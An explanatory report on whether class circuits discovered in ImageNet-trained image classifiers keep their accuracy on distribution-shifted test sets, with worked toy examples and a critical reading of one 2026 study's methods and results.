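# Do circuits found on ImageNet keep their accuracy under distribution shift?

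## Circuits, circuit accuracy and distribution shift

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Many of the most closely studied classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "tench" and "revolver". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, look for circuits in these classifiers. A circuit is a subset of the network's internal components that is enough to carry out one behaviour, which here is always recognising one class. Researchers usually select a circuit using a small batch of ordinary photographs of that class, so it may not work on unusual ones, such as a crocodile on a city street or a blurry shot. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether it does.

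### From channels to class scores

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer has filters, small grids of learned weights that slide across the layer's input. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant. A step called ReLU then sets negative results to zero. This produces a map, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern appears and low values elsewhere. The next layer's filters take all of these channels as input. Early channels tend to respond to edges and curves, and later ones to things like wheels or dog heads.

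Anani and colleagues mainly used ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. A ResNet averages each channel of its last layer into a single number. It then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those numbers, with a separate set of learned weights for each class. Its predicted label is the class with the highest score.

A component is any unit that a researcher can keep or remove. For ResNet-101, Anani and colleagues used the channels at four successive points in the network, which have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, for a total of 3,840 candidate components. They also tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch through twelve blocks. Each block has 768 output channels, and each channel is a component, for a total of 9,216.

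Removing a component means setting its output to zero (zero ablation). The weights don't change, and later layers receive zeros in place of the channel's map. The network is not retrained, because retraining could build a new mechanism from the remaining parts, and the aim is to find one that the full model (the classifier before any removal) already contains.

### From hand tracing to automatic discovery

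The first circuits in vision models were found by hand. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them, and found circuits by examining the weights of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. One of these circuits builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. They mention thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. Some neurons were hard to describe simply, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

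Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, replaced hand tracing with pruning, removing the connections that contributed least to a target channel. For one AlexNet channel, they kept only 13 of 12,864 upstream kernels (a kernel is the part of a filter that reads a single input channel), and the channel's output still correlated highly with the original. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, started from example images of a concept. Given 100 photographs of cars, their method recovered every unit of the hand-traced car circuit and found several more car detectors. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) extracted several circuits, each for a different concept, from a single query image.

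All of this work describes which units matter in a circuit, with less detail on how information travels between them. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) selects connections in vision transformers rather than whole components. It gives each excluded connection the values it would have on a copy of the image in which software has painted over the object, rather than setting them to zero. On a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, the resulting circuits reached near-perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the connections. The vision circuits of Anani and colleagues are the older, component-level kind.

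### Selecting a circuit by score

The ordinary procedure has five steps.

1. Collect images of one class. This is the discovery set, which the papers call a "concept dataset". Anani and colleagues used 50 images per class, for 100 randomly chosen classes.
2. Run the full model on these images and give every component a score.
3. In each layer, keep the highest-scoring fraction K. At K = 0.4, ResNet-101 keeps about 1,536 of its 3,840 channels.
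4. Set the output of every other component to zero.
5. Show the reduced network images of the class and count how often it returns the right label.

The second step offers the most choice. The simplest score is a channel's mean activation over the discovery set. It takes little compute, but a channel can be highly active on every image and have little influence on the network's output. Rajaram and colleagues saw this in a network they had trained on composite pictures. Their own method, which considers influence as well as activation, chose neurons that overlapped poorly with the most active ones. Removing the neurons it chose impaired recognition far more than removing the most active ones.

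Relevance scores try to measure that influence. The version that Hamblin and colleagues preferred, ActGrad, is easy to write down. For a channel with activation $a_{h,w}$ at each position of an $H \times W$ map, and a target quantity $f$,

$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

The derivative is the rate at which $f$ changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the activation gives a rough estimate of how much $f$ would change if the activation went to zero. Hamblin and colleagues used a channel inside the network as the target; for a class circuit, the natural target is the class score. Anani and colleagues define their relevance score more generally, as a mean attribution score over the discovery set.

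The third scorer, rank, orders the channels by activation within each image and then combines the orderings, so a single image with extreme values affects the result less.

All these scores measure a channel's importance while the full model is running, but that importance could change in the circuit, where many of the neighbouring channels are switched off. Partly to address this, Hamblin and colleagues included a method that prunes in rounds and recomputes the scores each time. It did about as well as scoring once, which is somewhat reassuring, although their circuits were meant to preserve single channels rather than class labels.

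### A classifier with six channels

Suppose a classifier has one layer of six channels and two labels, crocodile and heron. Each channel outputs one number per image. The discovery set contains three photographs of crocodiles, the third taken in open water.

| Channel | Activation on photographs 1, 2, 3 | Mean activation | Weight for crocodile | Weight for heron | Relevance to crocodile | Mean rank |
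|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 2.3 |
| Teeth | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3.3 |
| Water | 1, 1, 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Brightness | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Feathers | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Wheels | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

Relevance here is mean activation times the crocodile weight, because in a weighted sum the derivative is the weight. With K = 0.5, the rule keeps three channels, a different set for each scorer. Mean activation selects brightness, scales and water. Relevance selects scales, teeth and water, since brightness doesn't affect either label. Rank selects brightness, scales and teeth, and drops water because its high mean came from a single photograph.

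On the first photograph, the full model gives crocodile a score of 3×5 + 3×3 + 1×1 = 25 and heron a score of 2×1 + 3×2 = 8. The activation circuit, which sets teeth and feathers to zero, gives 16 and 2. All three circuits label all three photographs correctly, so the discovery set gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

The circuits disagree on a close-up of open jaws. Suppose the channel values are 0 for scales, 4 for teeth, 2 for water, 6 for brightness, 1 for feathers and 0 for wheels. The full model still answers crocodile, by 14 to 7, and so do the relevance and rank circuits. The activation circuit, which has no teeth channel, gives crocodile 2 and heron 4, so it misclassifies the picture.

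### Circuit accuracy, sufficiency and faithfulness

Anani and colleagues summarise step five, over all the classes they tested, in a single number. They call it mean circuit class accuracy, or cACC:

$$\mathrm{cACC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{Y}} \mathrm{CA}(C_c, \mathcal{D}_c)$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes under test, $C_c$ is the circuit for class $c$, and $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of test images of that class. $\mathrm{CA}(C_c, \mathcal{D}_c)$ is the share of those images that the network labels $c$ when only $C_c$ is active. If the crocodile circuit labels 8 of 10 crocodile images correctly and the heron circuit 6 of 10 heron images, circuit accuracy over the two classes is 0.7. Each image is tested only with the circuit for its own class, so the tester must know the class beforehand.

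This number measures sufficiency, which is whether the circuit alone produces the right answer. Sufficiency differs from faithfulness, which is whether the circuit gives the same output as the full model, including the model's mistakes.

The toy classifier shows how a circuit can be sufficient on an image but unfaithful to the model it came from. Suppose a photograph of a crocodile beside a wading bird has scales at 3, teeth at 1, water at 4, brightness at 6, feathers at 5 and wheels at 0. The full model scores crocodile at 16 and heron at 23, so it wrongly answers heron. The relevance circuit has no feathers channel, so its heron score falls to 8 and it correctly answers crocodile. Circuit accuracy counts this as a success, so a circuit can score higher than its full model.

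Researchers use "faithfulness" loosely. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if its performance on the task is at most slightly below the full model's. A circuit that corrects the model's errors passes this test easily, so their "faithfulness" is closer to what this report calls "sufficiency". Hamblin and colleagues computed the correlation between a channel's original activations and its activations in the pruned network across 2,000 images, which is closer to faithfulness in the strict sense.

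A sufficient circuit may also not be necessary to the network. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) compares sufficiency and necessity class by class in small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing a class's circuit brought accuracy on that class close to zero in nearly every case. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the best-performing classes kept most of their accuracy because other pathways could do the same job.

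### Distribution shift

Statisticians describe a source of labelled images as a probability distribution $P(X, Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data out-of-distribution when its distribution differs from that of the training data. It singles out covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes but the relation between image and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, a photo of a crocodile keeps its label when it is blurred. The set of labels also stays the same, so every test image has a correct label and accuracy keeps its usual meaning.

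Semantic shift introduces new categories. If a classifier has no label for bicycles, every label it could give a picture of a bicycle is wrong. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction on such images, and researchers normally test whether it can flag them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as independent axes, so one image can show both, as a blurred picture of a bicycle would for this classifier. Accuracy on images from outside the label set is meaningful only if the tester has a rule for which label counts as correct. Of the four shifted test sets that Anani and colleagues used, three keep ImageNet's labels and one consists of objects outside them.

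For a circuit, distribution shift is most naturally measured against the discovery set rather than the millions of images on which the full model trained. Fifty photographs of one class will have much in common besides the class. If most of the dogs are standing on grass, a channel for grass can score highly, and testing the circuit on more dogs on grass won't reveal this. The circuit would then describe the discovery set rather than the class. This matters for people who want to use circuits to audit a classifier for bias or debug its failures. Rajaram and colleagues cite a classifier that mistook huskies for wolves because of snow in the picture. A circuit is of little help in finding such a fault if its contents depend on which photographs the researcher happened to collect.

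However, the full model often fails on shifted images too, so a circuit's failure on them doesn't prove that the circuit is bad. A perfectly faithful circuit would fail wherever the full model does. The clearest evidence against a circuit is an image that the full model classifies correctly and the circuit doesn't, like the close-up of the jaws. A circuit that succeeds where the full model fails is harder to interpret. The network may contain good evidence for the class that other channels normally outweigh, or the zeroing may have favored the class by lowering the scores of competing classes.

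## The four shifted test sets and what each one tests

Anani and colleagues tested their circuits on four shifted test sets: ImageNet-C, OOD-CV, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. Other researchers had built all four to test whole classifiers on unusual photographs. A circuit's score means something different on each set, because the sets shift the photographs in different ways and two of them contain only images on which a ResNet had already failed.

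| Test set | What changes | What stays the same | Accuracy of the full ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | Nothing | Everything | 78% |
| ImageNet-C (defocus blur) | Sharpness | Object, pose, background and label | 57% |
| OOD-CV | Setting, pose and weather | Kind of object | 20% |
| ImageNet-A | Many things at once, in photographs that ResNet-50s misclassify | Set of labels | 7% |
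| ImageNet-O | Kind of object, which has no ImageNet label | General style of the photographs | 81% |

The last column gives the scores that Anani and colleagues reported in 2026 for the full ResNet-101 network. ResNet-101 dates from 2016, so these scores are a poor guide to what current classifiers can do, but they are the right baseline for circuits taken from that network. The network has no label for any of the objects in ImageNet-O, so its surprising 81% on that set probably depends on which answers counted as correct.

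### ImageNet-C: blurred copies of ordinary photographs

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built ImageNet-C in 2019 by using software to damage ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Anani and colleagues used one of the 75 resulting versions, defocus blur at severity 2. Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens by spreading each point of the image over a small disc. It removes fine detail, such as the boundaries between a crocodile's scales, but leaves large shapes and colours mostly intact.

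Blurring a photograph is a clean form of covariate shift, because the object, its pose and its surroundings stay the same. If a circuit's output differs between the sharp and blurred versions of the same photograph, the blur must be the reason. If the full model still recognises a blurred crocodile but the circuit doesn't, the circuit probably depends too much on fine texture, or lacks channels for coarser shapes that the full model can use.

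Passing the blur test is less informative than failing it, because blur leaves the background in place. Dogs that stood on grass in the discovery set still stand on green grass after blurring, so a circuit with a grass channel could pass as easily as one without.

The discovery images and the test images also overlap. Anani and colleagues selected each circuit using 50 photographs from ImageNet's validation split, which contains exactly 50 photographs per class. ImageNet-C consists of damaged copies of that same split. The blurred test images are therefore almost certainly copies of the photographs that determined which components went into the circuit, and any peculiarity of those photographs is likely to appear in the test too. The result can show whether a circuit tolerates mild blur on photographs that helped select it, but not how it would do on blurred photographs from another source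 or on the other 74 versions in ImageNet-C.

### OOD-CV and ObjectNet: familiar objects in new settings

Unlike blur, OOD-CV changes an object's surroundings. Zhao, Yu and colleagues published this collection of natural photographs in 2022. The photographs differ from the usual ones in particular "nuisances", which are factors that change a picture but not the kind of object it shows. Anani and colleagues describe OOD-CV as a context shift, with objects in new settings, poses and weather.

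Of the four sets, OOD-CV most directly tests whether a circuit relies on backgrounds such as grass. A vehicle circuit that relies on a channel for roads should do badly when the vehicle is in a field. If the full model gets such a picture right and the circuit gets it wrong, there is good reason to suspect that the discovery set was too uniform. If both get it right, that is good evidence that the circuit doesn't need the usual background. However, the full ResNet-101 is right on only 20% of OOD-CV, so few pictures allow either comparison. A circuit that scores high on this set must be getting most of its correct answers on pictures the full model got wrong.

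The OOD-CV result also comes from only six classes. If one of the six circuits went from always failing to always succeeding, circuit accuracy would rise by 17 percentage points, compared with one point if there were 100 classes. Anani and colleagues report an uncertainty for the full model of ±9 points on OOD-CV and at most ±2 on the other sets.

Mismatched labels may also explain some of the full model's apparent failures on OOD-CV. The dataset uses broad categories such as "car", whereas ImageNet has separate classes for sports cars, minivans and convertibles and none for cars in general. Anani and colleagues don't name their six classes or explain how they matched the two sets of labels. Under a strict match, a prediction of "minivan" could count as an error on a photograph of a minivan.

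ObjectNet, a similar collection, would give a much broader test of context. Barbu and colleagues made it in 2019 by paying crowd workers to photograph objects with a mobile app against varied backgrounds and from varied angles. According to Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, it has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. The shared categories contain 18,574 images, or about 164 each. Its licence allows people to test models on the images but not to train on them. Anani and colleagues did not use ObjectNet. The workers photographed things that people have indoors and can move, so it leaves out categories such as crocodiles.

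Barbu and colleagues found that leading classifiers did about 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Borji suspected that part of this drop came from clutter, since most ImageNet photographs show one object and ObjectNet photographs often show several. He drew a box around the labelled object in each image and gave the classifiers only the contents of the box. In his own tests, accuracy rose by around 20–30%, and accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. The classifiers were still well short of their ImageNet scores, so clutter explains only part of the drop.

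Clutter is a particular problem when testing circuits because removing channels can have some of the same effect as cropping the photograph. Suppose a photograph shows a banana beside a bowl and the full model predicts "bowl". The banana circuit lacks many of the channels that support "bowl", so it may predict "banana" even though its evidence for the banana is no better than the full model's. A researcher could check for this by also testing the full model and the circuit on cropped objects. If the circuit's advantage disappears after cropping, it probably came from suppressing the other objects in the picture.

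### ImageNet-A: photographs that ResNets misclassify

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unedited photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose the classes so that confusing any two would be a serious error. They wanted errors like calling a Persian cat a candle rather than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier.

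To find photographs of dragonflies, for example, they downloaded 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife. Two ResNet-50s, which have the same general design as ResNet-101 but fewer layers, then classified ten crops of each picture. The researchers discarded a picture if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave "dragonfly" a probability above 15%. This left 8,925 pictures, about 11% of the original set.

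Many of the remaining pictures repeated the same few mistakes. For variety, the researchers kept at most 15 examples of each confusion between two particular classes, which cut the list to 1,452 pictures. They then chose 80 by hand, checking that each was clear and showed only one of the classes. With more time, they could have chosen hundreds more. The final photographs are hard for the networks but not especially hard for people. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students labelled about 90% of them correctly.

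This procedure guarantees a low score for a ResNet-50, because the researchers removed every photograph that their ResNet-50s classified correctly. A new ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch scored 2.17%. ResNet-101, which was trained on the same photographs and makes many of the same mistakes, scored 4.72% in their test and 7% in the test by Anani and colleagues. Typical classifiers score at least 90% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes.

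The 7% is therefore not an estimate of how often ResNet-101 recognises objects in everyday photographs. The first filter removed 89% of even the iNaturalist dragonfly pictures, which nobody had picked for being easy, mostly or entirely because a ResNet-50 had some success with them. Networks with other designs share fewer of ResNet-50's mistakes. DeiT-base, a vision transformer also trained on ImageNet, scored 28.2% in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

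Unlike the blurred set, ImageNet-A also has no single factor that separates its photographs from ordinary ones. Some have misleading backgrounds, and others have odd lighting, unusual poses or colours that suggest another class. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a swimming alligator that a classifier labelled a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames. If a circuit fails on such a photograph, the failure alone doesn't show which feature of the picture caused it.

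The full model misclassifies 93% of ImageNet-A, and a perfectly faithful circuit would too, so a circuit can score well only by giving different answers from the full model. A circuit with 50% accuracy, for example, would be right where the full model is wrong on at least 43% of the photographs.

The filtering also biases the comparison in the circuit's favour. A circuit can lose at most 7 points relative to the full model, but it can gain up to 93. When nearly all of the full model's answers are wrong, changing many of them has far more chances to help than to harm. Some improvement would therefore be unsurprising even from a circuit that had captured nothing special about its class. The toy classifier's relevance circuit gained in this way on the crocodile beside the wading bird. A high score on ImageNet-A shows that the remaining channels are enough to get the right answer on many difficult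 photographs, but not that the full model was using those channels well or that the circuit would reject a photograph of something else.

### Whether tolerance of blur predicts anything about natural shifts

ImageNet-C is a synthetic shift made by software, whereas OOD-CV and ImageNet-A consist of natural photographs. Synthetic shifts are much easier to produce and control, but for whole classifiers, robustness to them only weakly predicts robustness to natural shifts. Borji summarises the evidence, a 2020 study in which Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some models that looked robust were simply more accurate in general, including on ordinary photographs. Training on larger and more varied image collections improved robustness to natural shifts but didn't fully close the accuracy gap.

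Training a classifier on photographs repainted in the textures of artworks, so that it relies less on texture, greatly improves its results on synthetic corruptions. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training photograph, raised accuracy from 2.17% to 3.8%. Changing the network's design helped much more. A ResNet-50 with a different kind of internal block, called Res2Net, reached 14.59%.

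These experiments are several years old, and their results may not hold for newer models trained on far larger datasets. They do cover ImageNet-trained ResNets, the kind of network Anani and colleagues took their ResNet circuits from. But they were run on whole classifiers, and a circuit could in principle behave differently. Still, a circuit's score on one mild blur should count as weak evidence of how it handles new backgrounds and poses, which matter most if the worry is that the circuit describes only its discovery set.

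### ImageNet-O: objects with no correct label

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O alongside ImageNet-A, but to test semantic shift, in which the kind of object changes. They started from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection that includes the usual 1,000 classes and thousands of others, and removed everything that belonged to the 1,000 classes. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. The general style of the photographs stays much the same because ImageNet-22K came from the same collection process as ImageNet.

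A good classifier should have low confidence on these images. Hendrycks and colleagues mixed the 2,000 images with ordinary ImageNet photographs and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well low confidence picked out the ImageNet-O images. Perfect separation scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 16.67%, the share of the mixture that comes from ImageNet-O. ResNet-101 scored 17.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report accuracy on ImageNet-O.

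Anani and colleagues report 81% accuracy for the full ResNet-101. The score would be zero if the correct answer were the object's real name, so they must have counted some ImageNet class as correct for each image, probably the class wrongly predicted by the ResNet-50 that was used to filter the images.

The dataset's files support this explanation. Steven Basart, who helped build ImageNet-O, uploaded a copy to Hugging Face, where it is now on the Center for AI Safety's *imagenet-o* page. Each image folder is named with the code for an ImageNet class. The folder for the rock beauty, a yellow and black tropical fish, includes images of an angelfish, an archerfish, a Venus flytrap and a Blackburnian warbler, an orange and black bird. The dugong folder includes images of a walrus, sea lions and a manta ray.

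The file names give the object's real name followed by a number, presumably the ResNet-50's confidence in the wrong class. The number is above 0.99 in all of these examples. Software for loading image collections commonly uses the folder name as the label, so with this copy it would count "rock beauty" as the right answer for the warbler.

An accuracy of 81% fits this reading well. ResNet-101 would be repeating ResNet-50's mistake on about four images in five, which is plausible because the two networks are closely related and ResNet-50 misclassified these images with great confidence. This reading would also explain how the full model could score higher on unknown objects than on ordinary photographs. It remains an inference, because the folders show only how the dataset is organised and Anani and colleagues don't define a correct label for these images. But it is hard to think of another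 labelling that would produce such a high score.

Anani and colleagues write that they used the same 100 classes for every shifted set except OOD-CV, but that can't be true of both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. Each covers 200 ImageNet classes, and the lists that Hendrycks and colleagues printed have only 59 classes in common. If the 100 classes were drawn at random from all 1,000, only about 20 of them would be in ImageNet-A. At least one of the two scores must be based on fewer or different classes, so a difference between a circuit's results on the two sets could be partly due to the classes used.

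If the inference about the labels is right, a higher score on ImageNet-O means that a circuit reproduces the ResNet-50's error more reliably. The rock beauty circuit is scored as correct when it classifies a warbler as a rock beauty. A circuit that responded to rock beauties but not to warblers would score lower, even though it would be a better account of the class.

The score could still be evidence about faithfulness. When the full model mistakes a warbler for a rock beauty, a faithful circuit should make the same mistake, and a researcher could use that circuit to look for the channels responsible. But the full ResNet-101 gives the expected wrong answer on only 81% of the images, so a circuit that scores higher must misclassify some objects as rock beauties or dugongs, for example, where the full model does not.

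## How ordinary ImageNet circuits score on shifted images

Anani and colleagues selected each class's circuit once, using ordinary ImageNet photographs, and ran it unchanged on the four shifted test sets. To build an ordinary circuit, they kept the top-scoring fraction K of channels in each layer, without checking whether a different batch of photographs would lead to the same choice. With relevance scoring, these circuits lost some accuracy on natural shifts but did far better than the full ResNet-101. With activation or rank scoring, they lost about half their accuracy on OOD-CV and at least 70% on ImageNet-A.

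### Accuracy by scorer

For each scorer, Anani and colleagues built circuits of many sizes, measured their accuracy on every test set, and reported the highest accuracy across all sizes. The table gives these peaks, with the K that produced each in brackets.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (blur) | OOD-CV | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 78% (1) | 57% (1) | 20% (1) | 7% (1) | 81% (1) |
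| Relevance circuits | 83% (0.7) | 72% (0.7) | 73% (0.4) | 60% (0.4) | 93% (0.7) |
| Activation circuits | 80% (0.7) | 66% (0.7) | 36% (0.4) | 20% (0.4) | 87% (0.7) |
| Rank circuits | 81% (0.7) | 67% (0.7) | 44% (0.4) | 24% (0.6) | 88% (0.7) |

The three scorers are within three percentage points of each other on ordinary ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, relevance leads by at least 36 points. The reported uncertainty there is two or three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

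Dividing each shifted score by the ImageNet score in the same row gives the share of accuracy the circuit kept under the shift. The next table leaves out ImageNet-O because a higher score there probably means the circuit repeats another network's mistake more often.

| | ImageNet-C (blur) | OOD-CV | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73% | 26% | 9% |
| Relevance circuits | 87% | 88% | 72% |
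| Activation circuits | 83% | 45% | 25% |
| Rank circuits | 83% | 54% | 30% |

The choice of scorer matters little under blur but a great deal on natural photographs. A researcher would conclude that ImageNet circuits transfer fairly well after trying only relevance, but that they mostly don't after trying only activation.

Ordinary ImageNet accuracy barely predicts this. One reason may be the size of the circuits. If two scorers each keep 70% of a layer's channels, they must share at least 40% of the layer, which is more than half of each circuit. If each keeps only 40% (K = 0.4), the two circuits need not share any channels. The large circuits that do best on ImageNet may therefore score alike partly because they contain many of the same channels.

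The share of accuracy kept can also be misleading when the starting score is low. An earlier version of the paper, written before its transformer experiments, reported that rank circuits scored 47% on ImageNet and 40% on OOD-CV. That would mean they kept 85% of their accuracy, but only because their ImageNet score was so low. The later version reports 81% and 44%. The relevance and activation scores changed by at most three points between the two versions, so the rank results are the least settled.

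On ImageNet-A, the full model scores 7%, while the activation circuits score 20% and the relevance circuits score 60%. At most 7 of the relevance circuits' 60 points are accuracy preserved from the full model, and the rest come from photographs that the full model got wrong.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls with circuit size

Anani and colleagues found the same three stages in the accuracy curves of their ResNets. Very small circuits have low accuracy because they lack channels needed to recognise the class. Accuracy peaks at intermediate sizes, then falls as larger circuits bring back channels that support other classes or respond to misleading cues.

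The toy crocodile classifier can produce this curve with only two photographs, the close-up of open jaws and the crocodile beside a wading bird. Suppose a researcher adds channels in order of relevance, and adds the three with zero relevance in the order brightness, feathers, wheels. Each cell below gives the crocodile score, then the heron score.

| Channels kept | Channel just added | Open jaws | Crocodile beside wading bird | Correct |
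|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scales | 0 and 0 | 9 and 0 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | Teeth | 12 and 0 | 12 and 0 | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | Water | 14 and 4 | 16 and 8 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | Brightness | 14 and 4 | 16 and 8 | 2 of 2 |
| 5 | Feathers | 14 and 7 | 16 and 23 | 1 of 2 |
| 6 | Wheels | 14 and 7 | 16 and 23 | 1 of 2 |

With one channel, the jaws get no score for either label because the scales aren't visible. Adding the teeth channel fixes this, but then adding the feathers channel changes the second answer to heron. The feathers channel is responding to a feathered bird in the picture, not to a spurious feature. A fall in accuracy at large K therefore doesn't show that the added channels were spurious, since they may be good detectors of something else.

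The ends of the curve don't depend on the scorer. At K = 1, no channels are set to zero, so the circuit is the full model, and all three ImageNet-A curves must end at the full model's accuracy of 7%, however high they rise at smaller sizes. At K = 0, no information from the image reaches the final layer, so the network gives every image the same label, and circuit accuracy over 100 classes can be at most 1%.

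The circuit sizes that Anani and colleagues tried included K = 1, the full model, so the highest score on the curve could never be lower than the full model's. The method therefore guarantees that no ordinary circuit in the first table does worse than the full model. It does not guarantee any gain, and the 53-point gain on ImageNet-A is a real effect of removing channels.

The relevance circuits peak at K = 0.7 (2,688 channels) on ordinary and blurred photographs but at K = 0.4 (1,536 channels) on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. On photographs that the full model usually gets wrong, channels for competing classes probably do more harm, so removing more of them helps. The best size also depends on the network. Anani and colleagues found that ordinary relevance circuits in the vision transformer ViT-B/16 peaked at small K on all five test sets.

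### Choosing circuit size on the test photographs

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that Anani and colleagues chose K, the share of channels a circuit keeps, separately for each test set to give the highest accuracy on that set. The circuits that scored 83% on ImageNet keep 70% of the channels, while those that scored 60% on ImageNet-A keep 40%, so the scores in the same row come from different circuits.

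For a given class and scorer, the larger circuit contains the smaller one, because both come from the same ordering of channels. Reducing the larger circuit to the smaller one means removing another 1,152 channels. A researcher would need the labelled ImageNet-A photographs to see a reason to remove them, because accuracy on ImageNet was highest with those channels included.

Someone who uses circuits to audit a classifier usually won't have such photographs. They would select a circuit on the images they have, choose its size, and hope it also describes how the network handles unseen images. The relevant score for them is the accuracy of the K = 0.7 circuits on ImageNet-A. The reported peak shows only that this accuracy is at most 60%.

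The peaks do set some limits on how well a fixed set of relevance circuits transfers to ImageNet-A, assuming that both scores cover the same classes:

- At K = 0.7, the circuits score 83% on ImageNet and at most 60% on ImageNet-A, so they keep at most 72% of their accuracy.
- At K = 0.4, they score 60% on ImageNet-A and at most 83% on ImageNet, so they keep at least 72%.

The 72% in the earlier table is thus an upper limit for the large circuits and a lower limit for the small ones. A small circuit could keep a larger share of its accuracy simply because it does worse on ordinary photographs. The full accuracy curves are therefore more informative than the peaks, since they allow a comparison between circuits of the same size.

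Picking the highest point on a curve also favours lucky results, because when several sizes have similar accuracy, random variation helps decide which one scores highest. The ordinary circuits all peaked at exactly 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7, which suggests that Anani and colleagues tried sizes in steps of about 0.1. With so few sizes, this bias should be small on the larger test sets. It could matter more on OOD-CV, where the average covers only six classes.

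Blur is the only shift for which the original and shifted scores describe circuits of the same size, since all three scorers peaked at K = 0.7 on both ImageNet and ImageNet-C. Relevance circuits fell 11 points, from 83% to 72%, while the full model fell 21. This is the study's clearest evidence that an ordinary circuit can tolerate a shift, although the blurred pictures are almost certainly copies of the photographs used to find the circuits.

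A fairer test for the other sets would choose K using ordinary photographs and keep it fixed. Researchers could also choose the best K on one shifted set, such as OOD-CV, and test it on another, such as ImageNet-A. For relevance circuits, both sets happen to peak at K = 0.4, so this test would still have given 60%. That is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on tuning K to ImageNet-A itself, but researchers would still need a shifted set to learn that smaller circuits work better.

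### The ImageNet score and the choice of classes

Anani and colleagues measured the ordinary ImageNet scores on the same 50 photographs per class that they had used to select the circuits, so the 83% doesn't show how well the circuits work on new ordinary photographs. If the circuits scored 78% on new photographs, for example, their 60% on ImageNet-A would be 77% of their ordinary accuracy rather than 72%.

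The error is probably modest. The procedure has limited room to overfit because it ranks channels by their average score and doesn't search for the combination that best classifies the discovery photographs. But testing on a separate set of ordinary photographs would have settled the matter, and enough were available. In another experiment, Anani and colleagues used as many as 1,000 per class, far more than the 50 in ImageNet's validation split. They did keep discovery and test data separate when they studied circuits in GPT-2 Small, a language model. For each task, they selected circuits on 100 training examples and tested them on 100 new ordinary examples and 100 shifted ones.

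The OOD-CV scores call for particular caution. Relevance circuits score 73%, with a reported uncertainty of ±11 points. If the ±11 is a standard error, the 95% range is roughly 51% to 95%. Relevance circuits still appear to do better than activation circuits (36% ± 12), but the difference between activation and rank circuits (44% ± 13) could easily be chance.

The six classes also make the share of accuracy kept hard to interpret. The 88% for relevance circuits is a score over six classes divided by an ImageNet score over 100 classes. It could overstate the share kept if the six classes are unusually easy, or understate it if they are unusually hard. The right comparison would use the ImageNet accuracy of those same six circuits.

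ImageNet-A may have a similar problem, since a random draw of 100 ImageNet classes would share only about 20 with it. If accuracy varies equally between classes on both datasets, an average over 20 classes should be more than twice as uncertain as one over 100. But the uncertainties for ordinary circuits are two or three points on ImageNet-A and two points on ImageNet, which suggests that the ImageNet-A score may cover more than the shared classes.

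This suggests that the ImageNet-A score covers many more than 20 classes, and that at least some of them came from a separate draw. It's only a hint, because the spread between classes could differ across test sets. If the classes do differ, part of the gap between 83% and 60% comes from comparing different objects. A list of the classes behind each score would resolve this, as would ImageNet scores for exactly the classes tested on each shifted set.

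### Other studies of circuits and shifted images

These scores seem to come from the only study that has selected vision circuits on ordinary photographs and measured their accuracy on shifted ones. Other researchers have run similar studies, but to answer different questions.

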